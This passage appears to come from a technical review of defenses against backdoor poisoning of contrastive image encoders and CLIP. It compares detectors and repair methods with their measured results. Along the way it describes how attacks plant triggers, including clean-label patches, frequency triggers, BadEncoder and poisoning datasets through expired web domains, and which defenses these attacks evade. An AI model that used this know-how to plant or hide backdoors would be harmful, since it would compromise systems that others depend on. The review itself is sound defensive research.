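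Another approach is to check the labels with a second model whose judgment does not depend on them. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public CLIP model to estimate how probable each listed label is, and treats the 10% of images with the least probable labels as suspicious. *VDC* (2023) describes an earlier check of the same kind, in which a multimodal language model answers questions about an image and the defender compares the answers with the image's label. Both checks look for labels that don't match the image, so they give no reason to flag a picture of a bird that carries a trigger patch but is correctly labelled "bird".

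For those images, Xu and colleagues use the poisoned network. After five epochs of supervised training, clean-label poison tends to have an unusually low loss because the trigger is easy to learn, so they also flag the 10% of images with the lowest loss. They then fine-tune the network to predict the listed labels of images that pass both tests. For flagged images, they train it to avoid the listed label and imitate CLIP's prediction.

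On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%. FLIP's success rate fell from 99.2% to 0.5%, and those of three clean-label attacks fell to 0.1% or less. In the same tests, DBD reduced FLIP's success rate to 1.6% but left two of the clean-label attacks above 97%. We would expect DBD's results if withholding labels from the encoder mainly protects against false labels.

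CLIP doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Xu and colleagues added random noise to its predictions until it was right only 11.6% of the time on CIFAR-100, and every attack still failed at least 95% of the time. But 11.6% is more than ten times the accuracy of guessing among 100 classes. On photographs of house numbers, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. One of the three attacks tested there succeeded every time, and the other two mostly failed because the defense could detect them from the poisoned network's own loss.

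## Defenses when the encoder itself has learned from poison

DBD relies on its contrastive stage to produce an encoder that ignores the trigger. Huang and colleagues expect this encoder to be "purified" even when the training set contains poisoned samples. Their evidence is the SimCLR plots of two attacks designed for supervised training.

They cite three attacks on self-supervised training but put them out of scope because, they say, such attacks need control over other parts of training, such as the loss, as well as the data. This is true of only one of them, BadEncoder, in which the attacker retrains a finished encoder. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, the attacker releases patched images on the web for someone to collect. He has no control over the training and doesn't need to know the network, the optimizer or the settings. The third, Carlini and Terzis's attack on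 CLIP, also works by adding poisoned examples to the data.

The exclusion also conflicts with DBD's threat model, which lets the attacker change the training set in any way, including by stamping a trigger on some of the bird images and leaving their labels alone. The closest attack that Huang and colleagues tested is the label-consistent attack, which also alters only target-class images. However, its trigger is a small patch, and contrastive training on CIFAR-10 often fails to learn small patches. Their results therefore support the narrower claim that training without labels gives a clean encoder when learning the trigger would contribute little to the encoder's training objective.

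### Detectors built for supervised backdoors

Li and colleagues tested existing defenses on encoders that had learned the trigger. They again poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, mostly with their frequency trigger, and trained the contrastive encoders with SimCLR.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates the training images with the lowest loss, then trains the network to unlearn them. It assumes that the loss falls much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. This table gives the share of the poisoned images that it isolated:

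| Share of the data isolated | Supervised training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |

The contrastive loss falls at a similar pace on clean and poisoned images, so the very lowest losses are a poor guide to which images carry the trigger. Li and colleagues attribute the better results further down the table mainly to the low poisoning rate. But isolating 5% of the data at random would find about 5% of the poison at any poisoning rate, and ABL found nearly eight times as much. The contrastive loss therefore carries some information about the poison, but too little for a defense. A defender who discarded a fifth of the data would still keep more than a third of the poisoned images.

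SCAn treats each feature vector as the sum of a class identity and an individual variation, and looks for a class whose vectors fit a mixture of two identities better than a single identity. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it caught 63% of the images with the frequency trigger after supervised training and 28% after contrastive training. If triggered birds share much of their identity with clean birds, the mixture is hard to detect. Raising the false-positive rate to 2% left the detection rate for the frequency trigger after contrastive training at 28%. For a patch trigger, the same change raised it from 28.4% to 76.7%, not far below the 85.5% for supervised training, so the failure depends on the trigger as well as the training.

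Activation Clustering failed at an earlier step. It splits each class in two and takes the class with the cleanest split as the target, but in this test the target class scored lower than some unpoisoned classes. This may seem odd, since triggered images form a very tight group in a contrastive encoder's features. The reason may be the silhouette score, which the method uses to judge the split. For each image, the score is

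$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is the average distance to the other group. Take the earlier example of a tight triggered group at the centre of a class whose clean members are $R$ from the centre and $1.41R$ from one another. A triggered image scores 1, but a clean one scores $(1-1.41)/1.41$, or about $-0.29$. If a tenth of the class carries the trigger, the average is about $-0.16$, which is a poor score even though the split is perfect. The method looks for two well-separated groups, and a dense group inside a broad one doesn't qualify.

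Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images. This works if the trigger relies on separate neurons from those that clean images use. Removing about 240 neurons eliminated the supervised backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. With the contrastive encoder, attack success and clean accuracy fell together, and stopping the attack required removing almost every neuron.

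The results for Neural Cleanse are harder to interpret. The method searches for the smallest trigger that sends images to each class, and flags a class whose trigger is unusually small. It raises an alarm when its anomaly index exceeds 2. For the patch, the index was 4.57 after supervised training and 1.09 after contrastive training, so the method detected only the supervised backdoor. For the frequency trigger, the index was 1.47 and 0.72, so it missed both backdoors, although Li and colleagues count supervised attacks among its successes. The frequency trigger covers the whole image, so a search for small triggers is poorly suited to finding it, however the victim trains the network.

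STRIP lays other pictures over an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it should if the trigger determines it. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 1.1% of the triggered inputs after contrastive training, no better than chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of triggered and clean features. But an overlaid picture may also weaken a trigger that is a faint frequency pattern, which could cause a similar failure after supervised training.

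### How far the test of decoupled training went

Li and colleagues also tested DBD, but only its filter. They reason that a victim of a contrastive attack already carries out DBD's first two stages by training an encoder without labels and fitting a head to it, so they plotted such a classifier's confidence on poisoned images and on clean images of the target class. Confidence was similar for the two groups and varied less for the poisoned images. They conclude that no confidence threshold would separate the groups and that DBD "tends to be ineffective".

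The first conclusion is expected, since a patched bird labelled "bird" is correctly labelled and the filter has no false label to find. If the encoder has also learned to associate the trigger with birds, the label fits even better.

The second conclusion goes beyond the test, because Li and colleagues report no run with DBD's repeated filtering or its 190 epochs of semi-supervised fine-tuning, and no attack success rate for a classifier that DBD produced. The fine-tuning changes the encoder, so it could weaken the backdoor, since most birds in the training set are clean and a trigger on correctly labelled images is often a weak cue in supervised training. But the network might keep using a trigger it already detects.

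Nobody in this literature seems to have run all of DBD on poison known to have backdoored its encoder. The nearest evidence comes from the reruns of DBD described earlier, where SIG, the clean-label stripe attack, almost always failed in one group's tests and almost always succeeded in another's. But the second group's SimCLR encoder resisted SIG when the head learned only from trusted labels, so the encoder evidently hadn't tied the stripes to the target class by itself, as an encoder does in a successful contrastive attack.

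### Deleting the densest images

Triggered images form a tight cluster, which can reveal the attack. Li and colleagues propose computing the features of all the training images, deleting the densest clusters and training a new encoder on the rest. They find the clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that starts a cluster wherever an image has at least $N_{\min}$ others within a distance $\varepsilon$. To choose $\varepsilon$, they compute each image's average distance to its $N_{\min}$ nearest neighbours, plot these averages in sorted order, and take the distance at which the curve bends most sharply, 0.3 in this case.

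The next table shows their results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The number of poisoned images left follows from the detection rate.

| Poisoning rate | $N_{\min}$ | Poison found | Poisoned images left | Clean images deleted | Attack success after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 17 | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | about 100 | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
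| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 30 | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 55 | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

The first setting nearly removes the backdoor, since the 13.3% is close to the roughly 10% that these researchers measured for triggers with no effect. However, it deletes about 5,000 clean images along with 483 poisoned ones. The stricter definition of a cluster keeps the clean images but leaves enough poisoned ones for the attack to still work.

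An attack can work with very little poison. With 5% poisoning, the filter found 97.8% of the poisoned images, but the 55 it missed still gave the attacker a 59.8% success rate. That is higher than in the second row, where 100 poisoned images remained. One reason may be that the attacker had poisoned half of the target class, so there were fewer clean birds left. In both cases, the remaining poison makes up about 2% of the class. A detection rate is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we also know how many poisoned and clean images remain in the class.

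OPTICS, a related algorithm that depends less on its settings, found 99.6% of the poison at the 1% rate with no false positives. It took 1.5 hours, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN. Li and colleagues don't report the attack success rate after retraining on the data that OPTICS kept.

They also tried to repair a backdoored encoder without looking for the poison. Channels that respond to a trigger tend to be unusually sensitive, so the method estimates from the weights alone how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input. It removes every channel whose estimate exceeds $\mu_k + u\sigma_k$, where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and spread of the estimates in layer $k$. With $u=2.4$, attack success fell to 14.3% and clean accuracy was 80.4%.

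The value of $u$ has to be fairly exact for the contrastive encoder, where only values between 2.2 and 3.0 worked, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 for a supervised one. Pruning itself needs no data, but Li and colleagues choose $u$ by finding the bend in a plot of clean accuracy, which does require data. Pruning after the second filter in the table lowered attack success from 43.8% to 12.6%.

### Breaking up the cluster during training

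Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute. In *DIFT* (density-based identification and fine-tuning), Zhu, Jin and colleagues try to avoid it by finding the poisoned images while the encoder is still learning. After each epoch, they rank the training images by distance to their $k$-th nearest neighbour and treat those with the shortest distances as possible poison.

Some clean images also lie in dense places, so the defender needs a second test. DIFT uses ten images from each class that the defender knows to be clean. Writing $a_{c,j}$ for the $j$-th of these anchors in class $c$, it computes

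$$\text{MinDist}(x) = \min_c \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \|f(x)-f(a_{c,j})\|.$$

A clean candidate should lie close to the anchors of some class, while a poisoned one lies further from all of them. DIFT keeps the distant candidates, intersects them with those from the previous epoch, and repeats this until the set stops changing. It then uses label spreading, which passes a label from each image to similar ones, to find the poisoned images the strict tests missed.

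The second test's success shows that the trigger cluster lies away from the center of the target class, although it is near enough for the head to label it as that class. In a plot for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the poisoned candidates are clearly further from the nearest class's anchors than the clean candidates are. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the clean candidates are unusually dense and probably lie nearer to the middle of their classes than most images.

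Next, DIFT trains the encoder on the $n$ images that it has identified, with a loss that drives them apart:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\sqrt{\|f_i-f_j\|^2+\epsilon} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \|f_i\|^2.$$

The first term pushes the triggered images apart, and the second keeps the feature vectors from growing without limit. The small constant $\epsilon$ only keeps the calculation stable. Contrastive training then resumes on the remaining images, with the learning rate reset to its starting value.

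Zhu and colleagues compared DIFT with the two defenses of Li and colleagues, using the frequency trigger on 1% of the data. These are the attack success rates for SimCLR:

| Dataset | No defense | DBSCAN and retraining | DBSCAN, retraining and pruning | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% |

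With MoCo and BYOL, DIFT left at most 5.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 2 points or less on the CIFAR datasets and by 3.3 to 4.4 points on ImageNet-100.

The comparison probably understates how well DBSCAN can do. Its 47.4% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 43.8% that Li and colleagues measured with their stricter setting, and far from the 13.3% they measured with their better one. The two papers' figures also may not be comparable, because a rate of 2% on CIFAR-10 is hard to reach if the test includes target-class images, which a good classifier assigns to the target class anyway.

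When Zhu and colleagues left out the step that drives triggered images apart, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time on CIFAR-10. Deleting the poison halfway through training therefore doesn't make the encoder forget the trigger. The later epochs contain no triggered images, so they don't train the encoder to respond to the trigger differently.

The paper also gives a proof that triggered images must cluster, but most of the conclusion is already in its assumptions. The proof assumes that adding the trigger brings any two images closer together by some factor, first in the pixels and then in the features. Adding the same pattern to two images doesn't change the difference between their pixels, apart from clipping, and closeness in the features is what needs to be explained. The case for density filtering therefore rests on the measurements, which come mainly from triggers that look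 the same on every image. Images with a trigger that varied from one to the next might form a looser cluster, though such a trigger might also be harder for the encoder to learn.

### Sparse neighbourhoods in image-text models

For CLIP, the advice is the reverse, to delete images whose neighbours are unusually far away. A CLIP attack needs so little poison that a triggered image is usually the only one with a trigger in a random batch of 1,024. Huang and colleagues use this as a defense in their study of poisoned image-text data. The defender trains CLIP on the untrusted data, draws random batches and scores each image by how isolated it is.

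The simplest score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, $d_k$, with $k=16$. A second score, the simplified local outlier factor, compares that distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

$$\text{SLOF}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

If a triggered image is 0.9 from its 16th-nearest neighbour, and each of its 16 nearest neighbours is 0.6 from its own 16th-nearest neighbour, the score is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) refines this score by raising the ratio for each neighbour to a power that depends on how quickly the number of images grows with distance from that neighbour.

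With a ResNet-50 image encoder, all three scores had an AUROC of at least 0.967 against ten attacks, including WaNet's warp, a blended overlay and several triggers at once. Methods from supervised learning were less reliable. ABL's AUROC was only 0.28 for the patch, so poisoned images tended to have higher losses than clean ones, whereas ABL relies on them having lower losses. Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output, had an AUROC of 0.97 for the patch with false captions, but only 0.49, no better than guessing, when the attacker left the captions unchanged.

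Huang and colleagues then deleted the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and trained CLIP again. The attack success rate fell below 1% for most triggers and was slightly higher for two. At a 0.01% poisoning rate, this means discarding about 230,000 image-caption pairs to remove about 230 poisoned ones. Clean accuracy hardly changed, partly because the outliers include a lot of junk, such as "image no longer available" placeholders still paired with the original captions. Deleting 1% was enough for the patch trigger.

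Scoring the whole dataset takes 15 minutes on four GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. Training CLIP twice takes more compute, around 100 GPU-hours each time. Detection was weaker with a vision transformer, so the researchers suggest finding the poison with a ResNet-50 and training whichever encoder the defender wants on the cleaned data.

One method deletes images in dense regions and the other deletes isolated ones, but both can work on the same kind of cluster, depending on how many triggered images the defender compares at once. If a triggered image is compared with more than $k$ others, its $k$-th neighbour also carries the trigger and is very close. With fewer than $k$ others, the $k$-th neighbour is clean and may be far away. Huang and colleagues also report good detection when 10% of the data is poisoned. A batch would then contain about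 102 triggered images, so this explanation covers that result only if the defender uses a much larger $k$ or smaller batches.

The isolation test also requires the nearest clean images to be far from the triggered image. In an image-only encoder, a successful trigger cluster lies near the clean target class, so a triggered image has fairly close neighbours even when it is the only triggered image in its batch. We should therefore expect the test to fail for these encoders.

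### Rebuilding the image from its features

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) confirm this in *DEFUSE*. They poisoned 1% of a dataset and let each defense delete up to 10% of it. The local-outlier method found 93.8% of the poison in a CLIP attack with false captions, but only 8.5% in the patch attack on SimSiam. Deleting 10% of the images at random would have found about 10% of the poison.

Their own method checks whether the encoder's feature vector still describes the image, and doesn't depend on density. The defender fine-tunes Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, to produce a picture from the suspect encoder's feature vector instead of a text prompt. The generator should draw a horse when given the vector for a clean horse image, but something like a banana if the encoder places a patched horse image among bananas.

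The feature vector has lost most of the detail in the image, so comparing pixels is of little use. DEFUSE compares the two pictures with a second encoder $\phi$, the public DINOv2 model. Writing $G$ for the generator, the score is

$$s(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x),\ \phi(G(f(x)))\big),$$

and a low score marks the input as triggered. The table gives the AUPRC for seven attacks. The test set seems to be about half triggered, so guessing would give about 0.5.

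| Attack | What the attacker controls | Local-outlier method | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on target-class images | data | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Frequency trigger | data | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| BLTO (optimised trigger) | data | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| CLIP with false captions | data | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | training | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | training | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | training | 0.69 | 0.90 |

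DEFUSE is the more general detector, but it did much worse at cleaning a training set. In the test with 1% poison, it found 92.6% of the CLIP poison, which cut attack success from 95.2% to zero. For the patch attack on SimSiam, it found 43.8% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded 49.1% of the time, hardly less than the 51.2% without a defense.

The choice of poisoned images probably explains the gap. The SimSiam attack targeted lorikeets, a kind of parrot, and put its patch on pictures of lorikeets. If the backdoored encoder treats the patch as evidence of a lorikeet, the generator draws a lorikeet, which matches the original. A patched horse at test time produces a mismatch, but the training set contains few such images. With false captions, the poisoned training images show all kinds of things and the encoder maps them to bananas, so the training images themselves produce mismatches.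 DEFUSE therefore seems better suited to screening inputs to a trained encoder than to finding target-class poison.

Chen and colleagues improve detection by training an extra classifier to recognise the poison, using 10,000 clean images. Detection of the patch attack on SimSiam rose to 99.8%, and attack success fell to 0.1%. Adding the same classifier to an older method, PatchSearch, raised its detection rate from 23.1% to 98.3%, so much of the high detection rate for this attack comes from the classifier and the clean images.

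The method held up moderately well against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker made small adversarial changes to the pixels so that the reconstructions resembled the triggered originals, which lowered AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the inputs raised it to 0.90. Putting up to 30,000 triggered images into the generator's training data made little difference, perhaps because the generator had already learned well what natural images look like.

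### Encoders that arrive with a backdoor

A public encoder trained on other data avoids the problem that the defenses above address, but it may have a backdoor of its own.

An attacker who controls the training has more power than one who only poisons data. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the patch attack on SimSiam succeeded 51.2% of the time, while BadEncoder and DRUPE reached 84.1% and 99.8% with the same type of network. DRUPE also makes the features of triggered images follow the distribution of clean ones, which makes them harder to detect. BadCLIP, which uses adversarial noise as its trigger, succeeded 88.9% of the time. Clean accuracy was around 60% for all three, close to the 65.1% and 62.9% of the encoders attacked only through poisoned data. An ordinary accuracy test is therefore unlikely to reveal these attacks.

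An encoder can be poisoned even if its publisher isn't malicious. Public encoders are often trained on images that nobody has inspected, and some datasets are only lists of links. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could have replaced 0.01% of such a dataset for very little money by buying expired web domains, enough for an attack on CLIP. Backdoors can also arise by accident, as the birthday-cake backdoor in a public OpenCLIP model did.

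The risk from a backdoored encoder depends on how the defender uses it. If the encoder becomes part of the classifier, an attacker only has to backdoor the encoder, and the trigger will work at test time even if the defender trains the head on clean data. If the defender uses the encoder only to check labels, as in the audits described in the previous section, the backdoor does harm only when the inspected images carry the matching trigger. Whoever poisoned the dataset would have to know about the encoder's backdoor or have planted it. A public encoder is therefore safer for auditing a dataset than for building the classifier, and a defender can reduce the risk further by auditing with two encoders from unrelated sources.

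DEFUSE can screen a public encoder's inputs, but it depends on DINOv2 and the image generator. If DINOv2 had the same backdoor as the suspect encoder, it would also represent the patched horse as a banana, and the generated banana would appear to match the horse image.

A defender with enough clean images can try to repair the encoder instead. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* does this by distillation, in which a new "student" encoder learns to imitate the old one. For each clean image, the student learns to reproduce the old encoder's similarity scores between that image and a set of others. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so the student isn't trained to copy the old encoder's response to it.

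Tests of this repair used MoCo v2 encoders that had trained with every image of the target class patched. With a quarter of ImageNet-100 as clean data, the average number of patched validation images wrongly assigned to the target class fell from 1,683 to 38, compared with about 23 for an encoder that had never seen poison. Clean accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5% of the dataset, the repair still removed most of the backdoor, leaving 54 errors, but accuracy dropped to 32.1%.
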